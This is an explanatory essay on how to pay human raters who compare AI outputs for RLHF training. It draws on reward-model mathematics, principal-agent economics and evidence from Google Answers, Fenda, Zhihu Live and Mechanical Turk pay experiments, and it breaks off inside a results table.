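# How to pay people who rate AI outputs: lessons from Q&amp;A sites, token networks, crowdwork markets and Wikipedia

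## What preference raters do and why their work is hard to price

Preference raters are paid to read two or more AI answers to the same request and record which one is better. Developers use these records, known as preference data, to train models to give answers people will like more, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Research papers mostly call the raters annotators or labelers.

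Developers buy judgments because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The work continues in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers on data platforms. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. AI models now also supply some of the judgments, and according to Lambert nobody outside the labs knows the exact balance between human and AI judgments.

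A payer can easily count the comparisons a rater makes, but finding out whether the rater thought about them is much harder, and often there is no answer key to check them against.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). One post in the paper is by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first ever date the next day. The couple will cycle to the beach, and he wants tips. In the human-written reference summary, he is terrified before a "first date after 3 years in a relationship". In an early model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring.

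A careful rater could choose either summary. The human-written one mentions that the man is nervous but gets his history wrong. He had in fact had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on an actual date. The model's summary contains no error, but it leaves out that this is his first date, which is the reason he is asking. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to put the essence of the post first, then clarity, then accuracy, but added that there were no hard rules for trading these off.

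Raters on that project first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Then they read the post and marked how confident they were that one summary was better, on a nine-point scale. Each comparison usually had only one rater. The team used only the rater's choice of summary for training.

The next step is the reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for an answer. The training rule comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, which turns comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

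$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Choosing A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27, while choosing B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.73. A surprising label therefore moves the reward model almost three times as far as an expected one, whether the rater noticed something the model had missed or clicked the wrong answer by mistake.

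In the last step, the developer trains the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this pipeline to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and the reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. The labels were clearly valuable, since raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

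Counting the pairs in a ranking overstates how many independent judgments the payer bought. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that a reward model trained on them as separate items overfitted in a single pass over the data.

### What the payer cannot observe

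Economists study this kind of situation with a principal-agent model. A principal (the payer) wants work done, an agent (the worker) chooses how much effort to put in, and the principal sees only an imperfect signal of that effort and must base pay on the signal. The resulting temptation to slack is known as moral hazard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, applied the model to preference raters. In their version a rater treats each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of the population would prefer answer A, the rater marks A with probability

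$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

In the 73% case above, a rater who is always careful marks A 73% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items marks it about 68% of the time, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. When opinion is evenly split, it is impossible to tell a careful rater from a coin-flipper, because both choose A half the time. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a pair of summaries from the Reddit project on which annotators split 11 to 11, and another pair on which they were unanimous. Any rule that docked pay for a wrong answer on the first pair would have penalized eleven people for their opinion.

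Liu and colleagues treat each label as a random draw from the population's views, and under that assumption a minority label is not a mistake. Whether a payer should accept the assumption depends on what the payer wants to buy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who supply evidence about some other matter, and raters who have authority to decide on behalf of others. InstructGPT's raters belong to the first group. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when hiring raters. For a developer with that goal, disagreement is error, but a developer who wants to learn what the public thinks is paying to find out where raters disagree.

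Even the first kind of developer has an unreliable measure of rater quality. On the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not improve the reward model, so a rater with a mediocre agreement score may still produce useful labels.

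It is difficult to pay raters according to how good the trained model turns out to be, because one rater's effect on the model can be too small to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose 40 raters contribute equally and one of them answers by flipping a coin. On a comparison where 73.1% of careful raters would choose A, the pooled labels now favor A 72.5% of the time. The reward model still learns to score A higher, and nobody could detect the careless rater by looking at the finished model. As Liu and colleagues note, developers also mix in AI-generated data and judge the result on dozens of metrics, long after the raters have finished their work.

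### Effort moves to whatever the payer measures

So the payer has to rely on some nearer signal, such as speed, or agreement with a reviewer. How strongly should pay depend on it? Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work with a linear contract, in which pay equals a base plus a rate α times measured performance. With a single task, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B'}{1 + r\,C''\sigma^2}$$

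Here $B'$ is the value to the payer of a little more effort, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, $C''$ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The worker should receive half the value of extra effort if $rC''\sigma^2$ is 1, and a fifth if it is 4. Noise makes income uncertain, and the payer has to compensate workers for that risk. Honest disagreement among raters is this kind of noise, so the formula already implies fairly weak bonuses.

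Work is harder to price when a job has several parts and only some of them can be measured, which is called the multitask problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder on the tested skills and stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In factories, piece rates can raise volume but lower quality. Similarly, someone paying raters can count comparisons per hour but can't easily tell whether a rater read a long answer to the end or looked up a doubtful claim.

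Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract can be a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. This holds in the extreme case where one part of the job is so essential that the output is worthless without it, nobody can measure that part, and any attention given to the other part is taken away from it. Any bonus on the measured part would then draw all of the worker's attention, leaving none for the essential part.

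The proof also assumes that people on a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks, which is doubtful for rating. Liu and colleagues start from nearly the opposite view, that without monitoring raters will drift into random labels to save effort. The summarization project's results don't settle which view is right, because its raters had a fixed wage but could lose their jobs for poor work. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons a rater completed, and got good agreement, but they also set a minimum standard for speed and agreement, gave regular feedback and fired the lowest performers.

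The more general warning is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. A rater's agreement with a reviewer may be a fairly good measure of care until money depends on it, at which point a sensible rater starts trying to guess what the reviewer would pick. The law applies again later in the pipeline, because the reward model is itself a measure and training strongly optimizes the language model to score well on it. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

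In many labeling jobs, a model now suggests a label and a human checks it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that using accuracy-based pay to keep people checking costs more as the suggestions become more accurate. Suppose careful checking catches every error but takes effort that a worker values at 10 cents per item. If the suggestions are right 80% of the time, checking raises accuracy by 20 points, and a bonus of 50 cents per correct label makes it worthwhile. If they are right 98% of the time, the bonus has to be $5, and the payer owes it on nearly every item, including those where the worker just clicked "accept". The same problem arises when a preference rater secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better.

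### Four ways a label can go wrong

Bad labels have different causes, and a payment rule that fixes one may do nothing for another.

Liu and colleagues model low effort as coin-flipping. The rater could have judged the pair properly but didn't bother, or had grown too tired. The resulting errors are mostly random, so they add more noise than bias to the reward model's scores. Higher pay for quality can help if the payer has a usable way to measure quality.

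Some raters try but lack the skill to tell which answer is better. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics may reliably prefer a fluent wrong proof to a clumsy correct one. These errors are all in the same direction, so collecting more labels from similar people will not average them out. Bonuses won't give raters the missing skill either, so the payer has to select skilled raters or train them.

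Dishonest reporting means that the rater forms one view and submits another. The rater may want to steer the model towards their own interests, a case other researchers have modeled, or may expect a different answer to pay better.

Gaming means raising one's measured score or pay without raising the quality the payer wants. A rater who recognizes the test items and is careful only on those is gaming, even if every label they submit is sincere. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a schoolteacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Better measurement can reduce the other problems without removing this one, because people can game the new measure too.

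Raters are not always at fault when their labels are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever was in front of them. Raters may also read the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. In experiments on two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A payer who fines raters for inconsistency is therefore changing what the model learns, and may be fining them for a badly written question.

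### Other platforms with the same problem

Websites have long tried to reward contributions whose quality is hard to check. *Dialog Markets*, an early proposal from the research organization Ought, connected that problem to AI training. In the proposal, a user brings a hard personal or political question and pledges money towards it. Human or automated contributors edit a shared workspace of notes that feeds the conversation, and a market mechanism divides the pledge according to how helpful each edit was. The paid edits also serve as training data for the software that is meant to take over more of the work. Ought recognized that evaluating many small contributions can easily cost more than they are worth, so it proposed occasional, in-depth evaluations instead.

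| Platform type | Who judges quality | When | What contributors receive | Do they see each other's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid answers (Google Answers; Fenda and Zhihu Live in China) | The customer | After delivery | Cash, at a price set beforehand | Often, sometimes for a fee |
| Crowdwork (Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks) | The client | After submission | Piece rate, sometimes a performance bonus | Usually not |
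| Reputation site (Stack Overflow, for programming questions) | Other users, by voting | Any time after posting | Points and site privileges | Yes |
| Token and audience payouts (the blogging site Steemit; X) | The audience, by votes or attention | After posting | Tokens or cash, divided by formula | Yes |
| Volunteer encyclopedia (Wikipedia) | Other editors | Continuously | Recognition; no wage from the site | Yes |
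| Dialog market (Ought's proposal) | Evaluators for a few edits, a predictive model for the rest | Occasionally | A share of the pledged money | Yes |
| Preference rating | The developer or its data vendor | Usually on a sample | Hourly wage or piece rate, sometimes a bonus | Usually not |

The last column matters for anyone who wants to pay for agreement, because people who can see each other's verdicts can copy them. Preference raters mostly work alone, but the separation is rarely complete. Raters on the summarization project discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, or some researchers may have just gone along with the others.

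## Cash for answers: Google Answers, Fenda and Zhihu Live

On Google Answers, people who wanted a better answer from a stranger could offer more money. Users bought almost 58,000 answers between April 2002 and the end of 2006, and the prices, ratings and tips were public. Economists have used these records, and an experiment on the live site, to study what users got for paying more.

### How Google Answers worked

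On Google Answers, an asker posted a question and named a price between $2 and $200. Google also charged a 50-cent listing fee, which it kept even if nobody answered. Only people Google had approved, whom it called researchers, could give the official answer. Google chose them for their skill at searching and did not claim they were experts in any particular subject. Regner (2009), in *Social Preferences?*, counted 571 researchers over the life of the service.

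Before answering a question, an answerer locked it for four hours, or eight if the price was $100 or more, and nobody else could answer it during that time. After reading the answer, the asker could request a clarification, have the question posted again or apply for a refund. If the asker accepted the answer, the answerer received 75% of the price and Google kept the rest, so a $20 question paid $15. The asker could then rate the answer from one to five stars and add a tip of up to $100, all of which went to the answerer. A question that nobody took expired after 30 days. Other users could post comments for free, and sometimes a comment resolved the question before an answerer got to it.

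Askers rarely complained. Regner found 182 refunds among 57,833 answers, about 0.3%. Edelman (2004), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, found that 97% of rated answers received four stars or more. Anyone could see each answerer's average rating, number of answers and number of refunds.

### What a higher price bought

Askers tend to offer more for harder questions, so a simple comparison of cheap and expensive questions can't separate the effect of price from that of difficulty. In *Knowledge Market Design*, Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) dealt with this by posting questions and setting the prices themselves.

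The researchers took 100 real questions from the Internet Public Library, a free reference service staffed by volunteers and student librarians. They wanted questions on which more work would produce a better answer. For example, they estimated that someone could spend anywhere from 20 minutes to five hours answering a question about women's rights in Afghanistan. Research assistants tried every question first, and the researchers dropped any that took the assistants less than ten minutes or more than thirty.

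Each of four offers went with 25 questions:

| Offer | Answerer's pay for a satisfactory answer, after Google's cut | Answers analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.00 | 17 |
| $30 | $22.50 | 23 |
| $20, plus a promised $10 tip for any answer | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20, plus a promised $10 tip if the answer was satisfactory | $25.00 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues posted the questions in the second half of 2005, using a new user name each time so that answerers would not recognize a repeat customer. To judge quality, they hired sixteen graduate students who had taken a course in reference work. Eight students read each answer without knowing its price, its author or the author's reputation. They scored seven features, such as thoroughness and the credibility of the sources, then gave an overall mark from one to five. The students earned a flat $15 an hour and judged at most 25 answers a day. Their pooled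 marks were quite consistent, with a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They also marked 125 answers from the site's archive, where ordinary askers had chosen the prices.

Chen and colleagues could not observe how long an answerer had worked, so they used word count as a proxy for effort. In 14 cases they asked the answerer how long the job had taken, and longer answers had generally taken more time (a correlation of 0.64).

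Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar went with about 12.6 more words and no gain in quality. Chen and colleagues concluded that higher prices lead to longer but not better answers. The evidence that price affects length is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from the archive. In the 75 experimental answers alone, the estimate was 7.5 words per dollar with a standard error of 23, so adding $10 to the price could have produced anything from about 380 fewer words to 530 more. The archive pattern may have arisen simply because harder questions had higher prices and needed more explaining, and the analysis did not adjust for difficulty.

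The finding on quality is more reliable. The experimental estimate was slightly negative, and a rough calculation from its standard error suggests that an extra $10 improved quality by at most a third of a standard deviation. The experiment could have missed a small improvement. The higher price may also have made a usable answer more likely, since 23 of the $30 questions got one, compared with 17 of the $20 questions. Regner found a similar pattern across the whole site, where answered questions averaged $22.84 and unanswered ones $20.19.

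In another experiment, however, Harper, Raban and colleagues reported that paying more on Google Answers led to better outcomes (*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, 2008). They asked 126 questions across several sites, according to *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), a University of Minnesota news release. Answers costing $10 or more were the best, while $3 answers were no better than free ones from Yahoo! Answers.

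Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The other team's judges were English undergraduates, who may have mistaken length for quality. They also graded the official answer together with the free comments, although only the official answerer was paid. A third possible explanation is how Google advised askers to set prices. It recommended $2 to $5 for a question that a single link could answer, $10 to $15 for half an hour's work, and $20 to $50 for at least half an hour. By that advice, a $10 question called for a different job from a $3 one, but $20 and $30 questions fell in the same band.

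Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010), in *Why Pay?*, studied 400 paid questions on Mahalo Answers, where anybody could answer and several people often did. Offers above $3 attracted 1.25 times as many answers as $1 offers, and 1.33 times as many from people with good past ratings. The answers were also longer. The best answer was somewhat more likely to get a good rating from the asker, but the difference could have been due to chance. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this explains the earlier conflict, because a higher reward can bring in more good answers even if it may not improve the best one. Their evidence is only suggestive, since askers set the prices and did the rating.

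So a developer who raises the pay per comparison and changes nothing else may mostly get more visible effort. Chen and colleagues suspect that answerers who didn't know how to improve an answer made it longer to justify the fee. Raters who are asked to explain their choices might do the same, writing three sentences instead of one without checking any more carefully. Raters who only click on A or B have little way to show extra care except time spent on the page, which they can increase by leaving it open. This isn't an argument for low pay, because the $3 answers suggest that a price can be too low to buy careful work at all.

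### Reputation predicted quality, but nobody assigned it

In the same experiment, an answerer's reputation predicted quality better than price did. One extra star in the average rating went with 1,369 more words and significantly higher marks. Nearly everyone on the site scored between four and five, so a whole star is a huge gap, but even a tenth of a star corresponds to about 137 words. The judges didn't know the answerers' reputations, so reputation can't have influenced their marks.

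The role of reputation is less clear. Chen and colleagues controlled the prices, but answerers arrived with ratings they had already earned and chose which questions to lock. Those with high ratings may simply have been better at searching. They may also have been more careful because a bad rating would stay on their profile, or better at picking questions that suited them. Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation and recommend that knowledge markets have reputation systems. To test it, someone would have to hide the ratings of randomly chosen answerers and see whether their work got worse.

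A payer can use reputation to hire well if either of the first two explanations is true, but publishing scores will make people try harder only if the second is true.

Edelman's data suggest some learning on the job. Ratings and tips rose with experience, and people who went on to answer many questions had done no better in their first ten than those who dropped out. Some of this learning may have been about pleasing customers. Experienced answerers wrote longer answers with more links, which askers rewarded, though only slightly. But when Chen and colleagues took reputation into account, their blind judges gave experienced answerers no better marks.

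Edelman also found that the payment scheme discouraged specializing. Answerers who kept to a few subjects got higher ratings and bigger tips, but they earned less per hour because they passed up well-paid questions in other fields. Beginners made roughly $7.61 an hour, and probably somewhat more, because Edelman had to count the time a question spent waiting as work. Edelman suggested that Google could improve quality by requiring answerers to stay within their field. A data vendor that lets raters take any task at a posted rate gives its medical and legal experts the same incentive to work outside their fields.

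Money only partly explains why people kept answering. *The incentive structure in an online information market* (Raban, 2008) covers 523 answerers and about 52,000 answers. The best predictor of participation was the tip an answerer could expect. Among frequent answerers, comments from other users and ratings came next, whereas occasional answerers responded more to the price. Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid had also found, in *How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives in the Google Answers knowledge sharing market* (2007), that comments explained some participation that price and tips did not. These are correlations, and they concern how much people answered rather than how well. Still, most preference raters get no comments from anyone, so a payer who relies on cash alone is probably neglecting another incentive.

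### Tips after the work

Google introduced tipping in October 2002, six months after the launch. Askers tipped only 6 of the next 1,000 answers, but by December they were tipping about a fifth. From October 2002 until the site closed, they tipped 23.5% of answers, and the median tip was $5.

Tipping was optional, and askers already had their answer when they decided whether to tip. Regner tested whether they tipped out of gratitude, which economists call reciprocity, or out of self-interest, since a reputation for tipping might get them better service next time. Both motives seem to have played a part. People who only ever posted one question, and so had little to gain from a reputation, still tipped about 15% of the time, while those who posted ten or more tipped 35% of the time. Askers were more likely to tip if the answer was long for its price or if the answerer had added a clarification.

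The site's closure made it possible to test whether customers tipped out of self-interest. On November 28, 2006, Google announced that it would soon stop taking questions, so a reputation for tipping was no longer useful. Repeat customers still tipped for 44% of the 68 prompt answers they received after that. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that tipping collapsed.

It is less clear whether tips improved the work. Regner found that answerers wrote more for askers with a long record of tipping, which they could look up. He also reports that effort, measured in words per dollar, rose after tipping began, but only when adjusted for rising prices over the years. The unadjusted figure fell from 56 words per dollar to 52. There was also no similar site without tipping for comparison. Both findings rely on word count, so tips may have bought longer answers, as higher prices did, rather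 than better ones.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, promising a $10 tip had no significant effect on the length or quality of the answers. Quality also did not differ detectably between unconditional tips and tips that depended on a satisfactory answer. One possible reason is that every promise came from a new account with no history of paying promised tips.

Buyers decide whether to give an ordinary tip after seeing the finished work, so the worker has to guess what will please them. With a promised bonus, the payer commits to a rule before the work begins, such as an extra dollar for passing a check. The worker knows what to aim for, which makes the incentive clearer but also easier to game. Experiments on Mechanical Turk have mostly tested promised bonuses. The conditional tip in Chen and colleagues' experiment fell in between, because they promised the money in advance but left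 "satisfactory" undefined.

Tips are a poor main incentive for preference raters. An asker on Google Answers read the answer and could judge whether it helped, but a developer receives thousands of labels and has no reason to tip for any one of them unless somebody reviews it. A developer that pays for reviews could instead promise a bonus based on them. A tip could still reward something the developer hadn't anticipated, such as pointing out that both answers rely on the same false claim.

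### Fenda let experts set the price

On Fenda, a Chinese app launched in May 2016, experts set their own prices. An asker paid a chosen expert, who had 48 hours to answer in a one-minute voice message. If the expert didn't answer in time, the asker got a refund. Anyone else could then listen to the answer for 1 yuan (about 14 cents), which the asker and the expert split equally. Fenda took 10% of users' earnings.

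Jan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems*, collected 212,082 answers from Fenda's first eleven weeks. The app's 4,370 verified experts gave 81% of them. Most answers (85%) came within a day, but experts who charged more were no quicker. The refund deadline probably mattered more than price, since fewer than 1% of answers arrived after it.

Because askers earned money from listeners, each question was a small investment. After Fenda's cut, an asker earned about 6.3 cents per listener, so a question at the experts' average price of $2.90 needed 46 listeners to break even. Experts' answers drew 27 on average. Even so, 40% of all questions made a profit for the asker. Jan and colleagues found 111 "bounty hunters" who asked questions to make money. They were 0.13% of askers but had asked 11% of the questions. They picked experts who charged about 80 cents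 and drew about 15 listeners, which works out to a profit of somewhat under 20 cents a question. One person asked more than 1,300 questions and made $194.

It is unclear whether these askers were gaming the system. They had to think of questions that other people would pay to hear answered, which was what Fenda wanted, but they may also have swamped the experts and made it harder for others to get a reply. Other cases look worse. In one, an answerer received 309 of 435 questions from a single asker, who never questioned anyone else and paid 16 cents each time. Jan and colleagues suspect that the two were working together to make the answerer look popular. The answerer made $690 in total, and the asker made $244 from listeners.

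Fenda's payments did not depend directly on the quality of the answers, which Jan and colleagues did not measure. Famous people could earn a lot, though their answers may or may not have been right. An earlier version of the study, *Analyzing Payment Based Question and Answering Service* (2017), reported that the top 5% of answerers took about 90% of the profit. The highest earner was a Chinese billionaire's son who answered questions about gossip and investment for $500 each. On average, 9,484 people paid to listen to each of his answers.

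### Paid talks and free answers on Zhihu

Paying for one kind of contribution might make people less willing to give another kind for free. The launch of Zhihu Live in May 2016 made it possible to test this. It let users of Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, charge admission to live talks, while written answers on the site remained unpaid.

Wang, Li and Hui (2022), in *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover*, compared people who hosted talks with similar users who did not. In the short run, hosts wrote between 9.4% and 40.8% more free answers than the comparison group, with no significant change in quality. Activity was falling across the site, but it fell less among hosts. A summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work, reports a fall of 18.3% for the 2,240 hosts and 32.8% for the 4,467 non-hosts.

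Wang and colleagues think hosts were building a reputation. Nobody can sample a talk before paying, so free answers serve as advertising, and hosts who wrote more of them could charge more and draw bigger audiences. The effect faded over time and eventually turned negative for people who soon gave up hosting, possibly because payment crowded out voluntary work. Users also chose whether to host. Matching hosts with similar non-hosts helps account for this, but someone planning a talk may have been about to become more active anyway.

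If the advertising explanation is right, the result probably won't carry over to preference raters. Their labels go into a private dataset, so careful work can't attract future customers the way a Zhihu host's free public answers can.

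## Piece rates and performance bonuses in crowdwork

Much of the experimental evidence on paying people for small online judgments comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in late 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Kauffman (2026), a former worker there, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers. They filled in surveys, moderated content and labeled data for AI, usually for a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed task. Researchers could hire hundreds of workers for the same ten-minute job, vary the pay at random and compare the results.

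### How a Mechanical Turk task worked

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients, called requesters, posted tasks with a description, a price and sometimes entry conditions, such as living in the United States. Workers browsed the listings, previewed tasks and accepted the ones they wanted. After a worker submitted a task, the requester could inspect the result and approve or reject it. Approval triggered a payment to the worker and a fee to Amazon, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *ApproveAssignment*. If the requester rejected the work, the worker got nothing and their approval rating, which many requesters used to screen applicants, fell.

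If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically after a delay the requester had set. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) put the standard limit at 30 days. Requesters could add a bonus only to work they had already approved.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject a task only if the worker had clearly made no effort, because honest mistakes could come from unclear instructions. But Amazon left the decision to the requester and did not rule on whether a rejection was fair, so someone who had worked carefully on a vague task couldn't be sure of getting paid.

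### What a piece rate rewards

Suppose a payer offers 10 cents per comparison. A rater who spends two minutes on each one finishes 30 an hour and earns $3, while a rater who spends 20 seconds finishes 180 and earns $18. Doubling the rate widens the gap from $15 an hour to $30, though the ratio stays at six to one, so a rater gives up more money by being careful.

Rejecting wrong answers only partly removes the advantage of rushing. Even if the payer has a perfect answer key and pays only for correct choices, the fast rater can guess at random, get half the answers right, and still make $9 an hour. That is three times what the careful rater makes with no mistakes. To equalize their earnings, the payer would have to reject five out of six of the fast rater's answers, but a guesser choosing between two options is wrong only about half the time. The payer needs some further threat, such as cutting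 off future work.

A piece rate also pays the least per hour for the hardest items. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, warns against uniform pay per item for this reason and recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes. In preference rating, the slow comparisons often involve long answers with one subtle error, and developers probably need careful raters most for these.

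Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, tested whether workers really rush. Their workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and drew boxes around dips that might be caused by a planet passing in front of it. The researchers used graphs with artificial dips in known places so they could score the answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to three kinds of pay, none of which depended on accuracy, and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be roughly equal.

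| Basis of pay | Rate | Seconds per graph | Share of dips found | Share of marks that were right | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each graph | 3.31 cents | 21 | 45% | 66% | $5.58 |
| Each minute | 8 cents | 35 | 50% | 71% | $4.80 |
| Each mark | 1.97 cents | 28 | 49% | 64% | $4.80 |

Workers on the piece rate rushed, but much less than they could have. They averaged 21 seconds, though the software let them move on after five. Workers paid for each box they drew made about 1.9 per graph, compared with 1.4 or fewer in the other two groups, and more of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues had suspected that such workers might "see" extra dips without being consciously dishonest. Raters paid for each flaw they find in an AI output would probably also report some that aren't there.

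The slower work also cost more, at about 4.6 cents a graph. Workers paid by the piece found roughly a quarter more dips per dollar than those paid for their time, provided there were always more graphs to look at. This is an argument for piece rates where errors are random and the payer can buy more labels. It is weaker for preference data, because raters who skim may all make the same mistakes.

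Piece rates have lasted longer than Mechanical Turk. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that collects exam questions for testing models in many languages, offers contributors 50 to 70 cents per question, or co-authorship instead of money. It pays more for questions that someone has to extract by hand and for covering several subjects, both of which are easy to check. After 2,000 questions, the rate drops to $50 for each further thousand, or 5 cents a question, which gives contributors little reason to submit many more.

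### Higher pay bought more work

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, tested whether a higher piece rate improves the work. Workers sorted sets of images and could do as many sets as they liked. The researchers advertised 1 cent per set to everyone, because a higher advertised rate might have attracted different workers. They then randomly assigned people to receive 1, 5 or 10 cents, with the extra paid as a bonus. Workers on higher rates sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

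Mason and Watts think anchoring was partly responsible, meaning that workers judged fair pay by what they had been offered. In a survey afterwards, workers paid 1 cent said on average that the task deserved 5 cents, those paid 5 cents said 8, and those paid 10 cents said 13. All three groups felt underpaid by 3 or 4 cents, so even the better-paid workers did not feel well paid.

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) offers another, simpler explanation for results like this. If the pay for a task is fixed, a worker earns more by finishing it to the lowest acceptable standard and starting another.

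In a second experiment, with word puzzles, Mason and Watts compared a piece rate with a quota, which paid workers only after they completed a whole bundle. The quota produced better work for less money. How much workers enjoyed the puzzles predicted the quality of their work better than how much they earned. The quota would be hard to copy for preference rating, because a rater can complete a batch of comparisons just by clicking, whereas completing a word puzzle requires finding the words.

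Very high pay can make people hurry. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, reports one worker's comment that people rush to do as many well-paid tasks as possible before others take them all. A payer could avoid this by reserving a fixed number of items for each rater. Survey respondents wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, mostly because they thought they could earn that elsewhere. So a payer who cuts rates in the belief that higher pay doesn't improve quality may lose the raters it most wants to keep.

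### Fourteen schemes on one rating task

A payer can change what the money depends on instead of the amount. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen schemes on a single task, in which workers answered questions about the content of a website. Some schemes were social, such as competition or appeals to norms, some were financial, and some combined the two. Four of the financial schemes covered every combination of incentive (rewarding good answers or penalizing bad ones) and method of judging answers (objectively or by agreement with other workers).

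Two schemes beat the control group, and both tied pay to other workers' answers. One penalized workers who disagreed with their peers. The other, Bayesian Truth Serum, also asked workers to predict their peers' answers. Shaw and colleagues concluded that people did best when their pay depended on anticipating how others would respond. This may have helped because thinking about what others will say on a factual question is a lot like thinking about what is true. The same incentive could just encourage people to guess the popular choice when the question is a matter of taste.

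Two successes out of fourteen schemes is fairly thin evidence. If none of the schemes worked and each had a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, at least one would look successful about half the time. The two that did both used peers' answers, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a payer should want a replication before relying on either.

Ordinary bonuses for correct answers failed, but larger ones might work. The bonus was 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment, and many workers may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

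### When a bonus improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why earlier studies of performance bonuses had disagreed. They ran randomized experiments on four kinds of task, with base pay of 50 cents and usually a $1 bonus. In the main task, workers proofread a 500- to 700-word article in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes.

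| Task | Workers | Change in pay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000, in six groups | $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos that others found | 1.3 more typos found |
| | | $1 extra for everyone | 1.3 more typos found |
| | | Base pay guaranteed for finding a single typo, with no bonus | 1.5 fewer typos found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited, in four groups | $1 bonus for judging 80% of pairs correctly | More correct answers than in any other group |
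| | | $1 extra for everyone | More correct answers than on 50 cents alone |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | $1 bonus for 90% of words correct | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | $1 bonus for 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No detectable effect |

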